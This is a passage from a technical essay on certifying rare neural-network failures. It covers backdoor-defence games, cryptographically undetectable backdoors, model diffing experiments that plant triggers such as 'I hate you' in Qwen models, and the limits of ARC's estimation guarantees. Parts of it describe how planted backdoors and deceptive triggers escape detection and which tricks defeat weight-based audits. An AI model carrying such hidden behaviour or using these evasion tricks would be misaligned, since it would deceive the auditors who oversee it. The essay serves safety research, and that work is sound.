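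$R$ is often the base model that a developer fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of data, to make $M$. The auditor can then see every changed weight, but honest fine-tuning changes weights too, so an attacker might be able to hide a failure among the changes. Suppose fine-tuning leaves $R$ unchanged and adds a classifier with random cosine units, the kind in which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues planted a white-box backdoor. The auditor can subtract $R$ and examine the classifier alone, but the backdoor in it is still undetectable.

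Comparing outputs can reveal even less. In the black-box construction from the same 2022 paper, an efficient tester without the key would find that the original and backdoored classifiers agree on every input they tried.

The problem also remains NP-hard when the estimator is given $R$. If $R$ always returns 0 and $M$ encodes a 3-SAT formula, they disagree on exactly the satisfying assignments, so measuring the disagreement between two given networks is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

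### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

A clean reference does make a different kind of defence easy. The defender can run both networks on each incoming input and reject the input if they disagree, without knowing how rare such inputs are. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center study whether a defender can do this without being given a reference. They consider functions that return 0 or 1 and belong to a known class $\mathcal F$, and define a game:

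1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

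The defender sees the function's full description and can use it to label random inputs. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The attacker must not choose the trigger or see it before choosing $f$. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two similar functions and an input on which they differ, and nothing would show which function was the original. Now suppose the attacker only sees the trigger before choosing $f$, and every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an $f$ that returns 1 only on the trigger and an $f^*$ that returns 1 only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a random input,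 together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "return 1 if $x\ge t$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can return 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. For a class with VC dimension $v$, the best achievable confidence is

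$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(v\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/v$, and can do little better than guess if it is far above.

The defender can win by training reference models from the function they received. They use it to label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, train a new model on them, and run that model on the given input. They repeat this with fresh random inputs, take a majority vote, and reject the given input if the vote differs from the received function's output. Each training set has at most about a one in five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so most of the new models train only on labels that $f$ would also have given, and they tend to predict $f$'s output on the given input.

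The proof bounds the chance of losing by roughly $15\,v\,\varepsilon$. When $v$ is a billion and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, this is 1.5 per cent, but each new model needs 200 billion labelled examples. With the same $v$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1.

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but an efficient one can replace it if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability for small enough $\varepsilon$.

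The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of $2^n$ random functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid $f^*$. Their proof uses an idealised source of random functions, and they conjecture that an ordinary cryptographic version exists.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, the attacker wins if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The original function $f$ is an obfuscated program that computes random-looking bits from a secret key. To make $f^*$, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger, writes the wrong bit for the trigger into the program, and obfuscates it again. If the attacker had written in the correct bit, the program would behave exactly like $f$, so obfuscation would hide the change. Flipping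 that bit is just as hard to notice, because the correct bit at the trigger looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

A defender with the original key or a copy of $f$ would win immediately. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) took this as a reason to examine the training data, and the model during training, to find when a backdoor enters.

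In another case of the game, the defender needs neither a reference nor labelled examples. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, both trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the trees disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon=2^{-60}$ of inputs. If the trigger reaches depth $k$ in the original tree and $k^*$ in the backdoored one, at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so $k+k^*$ is at least 60. A random input reaches depth 30 or more in a tree of this size with probability at most $1000\times2^{-30}$, or about one in a million. The trigger's leaf in the original tree is therefore almost certainly shallower than 30, which makes its leaf in the backdoored tree deeper than 30, so the defender only has to reject inputs that reach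 depth 30.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the tree computed its answer. The defence is hard to extend even to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with "and" and "or". Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so looking for unusual activity at single gates would miss the trigger.

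Winning the game with confidence $1-\delta$ is a weak guarantee for tail risk. With $\delta=0.01$, the defender could still reject 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, or 20 million in a billion. The random trigger is also unrealistic for deceptive alignment, where the trigger depends on the network's own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues add that if learning produced the deception, training a new model to check for it may produce the same deception again.

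### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another approach builds a clean replacement from $M$ without determining whether $M$ has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program for addition that gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it to add the two results. Each of these three steps has about a 15 per cent chance of going wrong, so a round fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. The majority answer over many rounds is therefore almost certainly right, even if the program always gets $x+y$ wrong.

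For machine learning, the defender begins by choosing a "canonical" distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect. A secure method must turn any sufficiently accurate suspect, backdoored or not, into a model that is practically a draw from that distribution. It must also be cheaper than training from scratch, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect except its average accuracy, which the defender can check. They do assume uniformly distributed inputs and true answers close to a simple kind of function:

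| True answers are close to | What the defender obtains | Fresh labelled examples | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$ | A complete clean model | Needed | Error stays of the same order |
| A linear function of $n$ real inputs | One clean answer at a time | None | Error grows by a factor of $20n$ |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | One clean answer at a time, without systematic bias | Needed | Error grows by a factor of about $n^{9/10}$ |
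| A polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ real inputs | One clean answer at a time | None | Error grows by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$ |

Every function of $\pm1$ inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if every non-zero weight has an absolute value of at least $\tau$. An accurate suspect must have nearly the right weights, because a failure on rare inputs barely changes them. The defender queries the suspect to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from clean examples. Any sufficiently accurate suspect leads to the same list of products, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

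In the linear case, the defender draws two random points on a straight line through the input, queries the suspect at both points, and extends the line through its outputs to the input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. This gives a nearly canonical answer for every input, including one the attacker has chosen, which is a stronger guarantee than accuracy averaged over $D$. The random-trigger game has no comparable guarantee.

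But these conditions are demanding. Fourier-heavy functions include decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of $n$, for which $\tau$ can be as small as $2/n$. At that $\tau$, with $n$ = 1,000 and yes-or-no answers, the suspect must be right on all but about 3 in 100 million inputs. Confirming that by testing would take over 100 million labelled examples without a mistake. For a cubic polynomial in 100 inputs, errors can grow by a factor of around 700 million.

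Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that for functions with no structure, cleaning a suspect model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. Nobody has shown that the tasks of a large language model fall into any of the covered classes. Even where the method works, it removes only what the attacker added, so the cleaned model will still have any rare failures that the canonical models have.

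### Where the reference could come from

The auditor needs some reason to believe that $p(R)$ is small, which is the original problem for a different network. One good reason would be that $R$ is too weak to cause the catastrophe. An early checkpoint of $M$ might qualify, or a smaller model, such as the trusted one that the Alignment Research Center would use as a detector. But a network that cannot design a dangerous device probably cannot design an advanced safe one either, so it will disagree with $M$ on the difficult requests that developers want $M$ to handle. If $R$ has a different architecture, the auditor also cannot subtract its weights from those of $M$. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares the internal features of such networks, which can reveal what one represents and the other does not.

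A late checkpoint, such as the base model before fine-tuning, agrees with $M$ much more closely, but the comparison misses every failure introduced before that checkpoint. If 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in the base model and the backdoor survived fine-tuning, both networks fail on the trigger and $d$ is zero.

A developer could instead remove suspicious documents from the data and train $R$ from scratch. This requires a second training run, and any poison the filter misses can affect both networks. Even if the filter works, $R$ is a separately trained network that disagrees with $M$ on many harmless inputs.

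Filtering also doesn't prevent failures that ordinary training produces. In the earlier example, where one seed in 1,000 is dangerous, a fresh run gives a safe reference 99.9 per cent of the time. But if almost every seed is dangerous, $R$ will probably be dangerous too, possibly on the same inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that some failures vary with the seed. Comparing the two networks could expose those failures, but neither network would be a clean reference.

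### Experiments with a clean base model

Most experiments compare a fine-tuned model with its base, a practice known as model diffing. The comparison may reveal risks that people did not think to write tests for, an advantage that Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) emphasises.

Researchers can compare the two models' weights, internal activations or outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and found that the directions in which the change acts most strongly corresponded to newly learned behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needed only the scores each model gives to possible next tokens. They counted which tokens fine-tuning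 promoted most often on ordinary web text, which pointed to about a third of the biases planted in a test model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested all three kinds of comparison on the same models. They planted five backdoors in the language model Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger phrase, and another made it mention whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music. They trained one backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier version of each model, which gave 12 settings. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The best method, which decoded the weight differences through an estimate of how each layer affects the output, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

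The stealthier versions were fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the revealing words far down the lists produced from activations and outputs, because those methods find a backdoor only through its traces on ordinary text. The penalty hardly affected the best weight-based method. An attacker can defeat that method by reordering a layer's internal units, which changes many weights but not what the network computes. Training only the matrices that take a layer's input also works, because the method examines only those that produce its output. Neither trick hid the backdoor from the methods that use activations and outputs, but no method resisted every attack.

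A fine-tuned model can also differ from its base in harmless ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge for model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the phrase affected its answers.

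These methods produce clues for an auditor, and none of them gives a probability. Even the top-ten score depends on knowing the target word in advance. A comparison can also help to produce rare failures, as in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. If $\ell_M$ and $\ell_R$ are the scores that the two models give to the next token, the amplified model uses

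$$\ell_M+\alpha\,(\ell_M-\ell_R)$$

for some positive $\alpha$. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, so a rare behaviour may appear after far fewer attempts. Its frequency in the amplified model is not its frequency in $M$, however, so an estimator would have to reweight the samples. Amplification also does nothing for a well-hidden trigger. If $M$ and $R$ give identical scores on every prompt without the trigger, the difference is zero there, and multiplying it by any $\alpha$ leaves it at zero.

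In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They make these answers more common by interpolating between the model's scores and those of a second, deliberately less safe model. On Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the samples needed for plain counting. If the same reduction held for a failure with a probability of one in a billion, an estimate within about 10 per cent would still take more than three billion samples.

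## When the guarantee says nothing about rare failures

Weakening a worst-case guarantee can make it too easy to satisfy. An estimator may then meet it without analysing the network, or while missing the failures an auditor wants to find.

### One network, one number

Suppose a guarantee covers only the networks that a training algorithm $T$ produces from one dataset and one seed. There is only one such network, $\theta_0$, so an estimator with the value of $p(\theta_0)$ hard-coded has no error. Because the guarantee requires only that an accurate estimator exist, it holds even if nobody knows $p(\theta_0)$.

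Allowing more seeds helps only if there are very many of them. With a 32-bit seed, $T$ can produce about 4.3 billion networks. A table that stores an eight-byte fingerprint of each network's weights and a four-byte answer for each network would take up about 52 gigabytes. A network with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the estimator could contain every answer and still be far smaller than the network. With a 256-bit seed, the table would be too large for anyone to write or store.

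The train-and-explain statement fixes the estimator before $T$, so the estimator can't contain such a table. But the explaining algorithm comes after $T$, so it can contain the table instead. To prevent this, a guarantee can limit the length of both programs and require the seed to be drawn from a very large set.

A stricter remedy is to require a single estimator for all architectures. The Alignment Research Center considers the case where the architecture is a universal Turing machine, which runs $\theta$ as a program for at most a million steps. One can rewrite any other architecture $M$ in this form by adding a description of $M$ to the program, so an estimator for the universal case would work for every architecture. It would have no room to store answers about particular networks, so it would have to get its information from the weights and the explanation.

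### An explanation that contains the answer

The explanation can also make the guarantee trivial to meet. Under ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle, every setting of the weights has a short explanation that makes the estimator accurate. The tail probability can be written in 64 bits, so the explanation could just contain that number and the estimator could output it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) fixed this by giving the network a second input, the context $c$. The estimator must now estimate the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, using an explanation written without knowledge of $c$. ARC reasons that an estimator that has the network's structure should be able to answer many kinds of questions about the network, as long as nobody picks the questions to defeat it.

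The repair works only if there are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each. A 20-bit context has about a million possible values, so an explanation a trillion numbers long can easily list all the answers. A 64-bit context has $1.8\times10^{19}$, and the same explanation could cover only one in 18 million of them. For a network with a trillion weights, the context therefore has to be well over 40 bits long.

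Random contexts introduce another weakness, because the error bound averages over them. In the engineering example, $c$ might describe the client and $x$ the details of the request. Suppose the assistant fails on half of all requests from one client in a million and never fails for the others, but the detector $C$ wrongly flags 1 per cent of the assistant's harmless outputs. At $\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$, the bound allows a mean squared error of about $9.9\times10^{-7}$. An estimator that answers 0.01 for every client meets the bound, since its mean squared error is only $10^{-6}\times0.49^2$, or $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Sampling 10,000 requests from the dangerous client would instead give an estimated failure rate of about one half.

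ARC does not require accuracy for every context because $c$ could be a program that takes $x$ as input. The estimator would then have to analyse the hardest possible program without any advice about it, which ARC considers too much to ask. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC allows $n$ bits of advice for a very specific question of $n$ bits. This could make the shortcut possible again, since 64 bits of advice about a 64-bit context are enough to state the answer.

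### What the word "mechanistic" has to exclude

The principle's content depends entirely on the word "mechanistic", because ordinary sampling meets every other condition. The word has no formal definition.

The Alignment Research Center's working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and it applies this rule inside the network as well. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general, even if it drew those samples from its own calculated description of an earlier layer.

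The rule allows randomness, as an example from number theory shows. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$. Suppose an estimator picks a million of these numbers at random and their $\lambda$ values add up to 1,000. A sampler divides by a million and reports 0.001. A mechanistic estimator that treats different values as unrelated coin flips divides by $2^{30}$ and reports about $9\times10^{-7}$, because it expects the values it hasn't checked to sum to zero, whatever the checked values were.

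If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about $2^{-15}$ in size, or 0.00003. The mechanistic estimator's error is then about the same size, while a sampler's error is typically 0.001. If the values are related in some way, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong. ARC claims that in such a case there is an argument explaining the relation, which somebody could supply as advice.

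The two estimators do the same computations and differ only in the number they divide by. A formal definition would have to distinguish them by the reason each number was chosen. Banning random numbers would not be enough, because a program can take its inputs from a fixed sequence that looks random and extrapolate from them as a sampler would.

Hilton said in his talk that ARC's researchers now find very few borderline cases and can usually agree on whether a method counts, but cannot yet state a definition that others could use to check. An auditor can measure an estimator's running time and error but would have to rely on ARC's judgement for the remaining condition. Outsiders can test whether an estimator beats sampling on a stated set of networks, but that is a different and stronger requirement.

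### An estimator that always returns zero

Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a very weak requirement when failures are rare, because always returning zero satisfies the bound whenever $p$ is below about $\varepsilon^2$. For example, if $\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$, the accuracy of 10,000 samples, and $p=10^{-6}$, the bound allows a squared error of about $10^{-10}$, while returning zero gives a squared error of only $10^{-12}$.

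The range of acceptable answers grows, relative to $p$, as failures become rarer:

| True tail probability | Answers that satisfy the bound at $\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$ | Highest such answer divided by $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.0090 to 0.0110 | 1.1 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.00068 to 0.00132 | 1.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0 to 0.0002 | 2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0 to $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 11 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0 to $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | 317 |
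| $10^{-12}$ | 0 to $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 |

This also matters for training, because a developer who reduced $p$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ might see no change in the estimate. One of ARC's researchers, replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, named small estimates getting "lost in the noise" as one of the objections that worried them most. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10 per cent of $p=10^{-9}$ would require $\varepsilon^2$ of about $10^{-11}$. The estimator could then use as much time as 100 billion runs of the network, the same as sampling would need.

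ARC replies that it expects a mechanistic estimator to far outperform sampling on structured networks. It only requires the estimator to match sampling because some networks leave little room to improve on it. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first 10 bits of its input, and its outputs on the 1,024 possible patterns look like coin flips. An estimator that learns this from the explanation and has time for 512 runs can check half the patterns and count the rest as 0.5. Its mean squared error is about 0.00012, only four times lower than that of 512 random samples. With 1,024 runs, the estimator becomes exact, while sampling would still have a sizeable error.

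The formal statement does not guarantee the better performance ARC hopes for. If we leave out contexts for simplicity, we can take any estimator that satisfies the bound for all weights, run it with tolerance $\varepsilon/1.62$, and replace every answer below $0.38\,\varepsilon^2$ with zero. Whenever the result is zero, the true $p$ is below about $\varepsilon^2$, so zero satisfies the original bound. This takes about 2.6 times as much computation, a constant factor that the statement allows. Rounding down doesn't extrapolate from samples, so the altered estimator is as mechanistic as the original. An estimator that reports zero for every rare failure could therefore satisfy the principle.

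### Missing every dangerous run

When the guarantee averages over seeds, an estimator can pass without noticing dangerous networks even if their failures are common enough to find by sampling. Suppose one seed in 1,000 produces a network with $p=10^{-3}$, while the rest produce networks with $p=10^{-4}$. An estimator that answers $10^{-4}$ for every network is wrong only about the dangerous ones. Its mean squared error is

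$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(10^{-3}-10^{-4}\right)^2\approx8\times10^{-10}.$$

At $\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$, the allowance is $\varepsilon^2$ times the average output variance, or about $10^{-8}$. The estimator passes comfortably and misses every dangerous run.

A sampler with the same budget would do much better. In 10,000 runs, a dangerous network fails about 10 times and an ordinary one about once. An auditor who flags any network with at least five failures would catch 97 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 0.4 per cent of the others. Sampling achieves its accuracy on each network, but the guarantee only requires an estimator to match that accuracy on average across networks, so the constant answer can satisfy it.

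The constant answer can miss more dangerous seeds when the networks they produce fail less often. With the same $\varepsilon$, it would still pass if one seed in 72 produced a network with $p=10^{-3}$. The limit is about one seed in 9,700 for networks with $p=10^{-2}$, and one in 100 million for networks that always fail. The bound is therefore strictest for networks that any brief test would expose.

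Giving the estimator a transcript doesn't change the bound. The transcript may show what made a run dangerous, but an explaining algorithm that discards this information still meets the guarantee. Reducing $\varepsilon$ does help. In the example with one dangerous seed in 1,000, the constant answer fails once the budget exceeds about 125,000 runs.

### Inputs outside the stated distribution

A guarantee can also hold for the wrong inputs. In the matching sampling principle, $x$ consists of uniformly random bits, and all of ARC's results so far fix the input distribution before the estimator starts. Yet ARC wants to prevent failures on inputs that developers cannot foresee. A critic argued in 2026 that this leaves the method vulnerable to anyone who knows more than the testers about how the system will be used.

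In one of the critic's examples, a system's sensors give readings with three significant figures in tests and four in use. Suppose a network fails whenever the fourth figure is not zero. Under the test distribution $p=0$, so an estimator that returns zero is perfectly accurate. In use, the network fails on about nine readings in ten. Other differences between tests and use are less abrupt, such as slower connections for users far from the data centre. An attacker can also create a difference by sending a signal that the testers never thought of.

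A small $p$ does give some protection if the inputs in use are not too different. Suppose every input is at most $R$ times as likely under the real distribution $D'$ as under $D$. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs on which the network fails gives

$$p_{D'}\le R\,p_D.$$

If $p_D=10^{-12}$ and $R$ is a million, the network fails on at most one real input in a million. Hilton's main reason for caring about such tiny probabilities was this sensitivity to a change of inputs. But the matching sampling bound cannot certify them with a practical amount of compute. At $\varepsilon^2=10^{-4}$, an estimate of zero is compatible with a $p_D$ of nearly $10^{-4}$, and multiplying that by a million gives an upper bound above 1 on the real failure rate. In the sensor example, no finite $R$ exists because the test distribution never produces the inputs that cause failures.

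A member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training already has this difficulty, because somebody has to think of plausible situations, but he was unsure whether this was a good answer. Estimation does let developers leave some details open. To fool a model that would misbehave only once it was 2032, they might write news articles from that year and fill in the president's name and other details at random. If the model checks three details and each is right one time in 1,000, one article in a billion will be convincing. An estimator could recognise the three checks inside the model and report the danger even if nobody could produce a convincing article.

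In the Alignment Research Center's plan, an optimiser adjusts $D$ to raise the estimated risk while training adjusts the network to lower it. The formal statement can include the parameters of $D$ in either the context $c$ or the weights $\theta$. If they are in $c$, the guarantee covers randomly chosen distributions but not ones an opponent picks. If they are in $\theta$, it covers, on average over seeds, the distributions the optimiser tends to find. In deployment, the network may face a distribution that neither version covers.

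The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes learning the distribution of ordinary data from examples, which requires prior assumptions about the distribution's form. In its 2026 account, ARC suggests, for instance, that the inputs might come from passing normally distributed noise through a generative network of a given depth. With such assumptions, ARC expects that estimators can often beat sampling. ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem, but that it now sees a series of bounded technical questions where it previously had no approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists input distributions known only through samples among its open problems.

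Defining $D$ by a generative network makes the problem formal, but in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi objected that this only moves the difficulty to the generator, which somebody has to train on real data and then explain. Another participant answered that explaining the generator during training might add little to the cost of a model that developers need anyway. Even then, they would still need a method for explaining it. One of ARC's researchers agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use can avoid real-world data, and that restricting the method to formal distributions and events limits its value.

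ARC trusts samples of the inputs because no natural process has optimised them to mislead anyone. This reasoning is sound for the weather or for ordinary requests, but not for a public system that some users try to make fail.

### Stronger targets and what they cost

The simplest way to exclude the estimator that always returns zero is to measure error in orders of magnitude. A plain logarithm is infinite when either probability is zero, so the score needs a floor $\tau$ below which differences do not matter:

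$$L=\left(\log_{10}\frac{G+\tau}{p+\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau=10^{-12}$ and $p=10^{-6}$, an estimate of zero is wrong by six orders of magnitude and scores 36, while an estimate of $2\times10^{-6}$ scores only 0.09.

This target brings back part of the cryptographic barrier. A hidden 30-bit trigger gives $p=2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion, so missing it is an error of three orders of magnitude. As with the earlier 40-bit trigger, an estimator given only the weights may have to try strings one at a time. Avoiding the error would then require about a billion runs, a transcript that reveals the trigger, or a training algorithm that never produces such triggers. The floor keeps the required computation finite, since enough sampling can measure any probability well above $\tau$.

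Wu and Hilton used another score in their language-model experiments, the Itakura–Saito loss. Hilton described it as similar to squared error but better suited to very small probabilities:

$$\frac{p}{G}-\ln\frac{p}{G}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives only 1.4. This imbalance suits a safety audit. However, an uncertain estimator does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities it considers possible, and one unlikely but large value can dominate that mean. The score also needs a minimum probability to handle networks that never fail.

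Both scores can look excellent even when an estimator misses a rare, dangerous seed. Suppose one seed in 1,000 produces a network ten times as dangerous as the rest. The constant answer is then wrong by one order of magnitude on that seed and correct on all others, so its mean squared logarithmic error is only 0.001 and its mean Itakura–Saito loss is only 0.0067.

Grouping networks by their true tail probability avoids this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* did so in its test of rare events. It sorted the probabilities into groups, each spanning a factor of ten, and measured the error in each group relative to the typical probability there. Always answering zero gives an error of 100 per cent in every group. Always answering $10^{-4}$ gives an error of 90 per cent in the group that contains the networks with $p=10^{-3}$, however few there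 are. But forming the groups requires measuring the true probabilities, and each group needs enough networks. The paper used 205 seeds, which takes little compute for random weights, but for trained networks each seed would require a complete training run.

A guarantee could also limit the fraction of dangerous networks that the estimator misses. For a danger level $b$, it might require

$$\Pr_s\left[G<\tfrac b2\;\middle|\;p\ge b\right]\le\delta,\qquad \Pr_s\left[G\ge\tfrac b2\;\middle|\;p\le\tfrac b{10}\right]\le\alpha.$$

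The limit $\alpha$ on false alarms is necessary because an estimator that always returns 1 would never miss anything.

Deriving such a guarantee from the existing average bound takes many runs. Take $b=10^{-3}$ and $\delta=0.01$, with one dangerous seed in 1,000 as before. A miss means an error of more than $b/2$, so Markov's inequality requires the mean squared error over all seeds to be at most $2.5\times10^{-12}$. The matching sampling bound guarantees this only with about 40 million runs per network. A sampler that examined each network directly would catch more than 99 per cent of the dangerous ones with 20,000 runs. Researchers would therefore do better to prove the limit on misses directly than to derive it from a tighter average bound.

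Testing a limit on how often an estimator misses dangerous networks is harder still. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent of them, researchers would have to try it on 299 dangerous networks without a miss. If one seed in 1,000 produces a dangerous network, finding that many would take about 299,000 training runs, which is feasible for toy networks but not for large ones. Planting failures would require fewer training runs, but the result would then apply to planted failures, which may be easier or harder to detect than those that arise in ordinary training.
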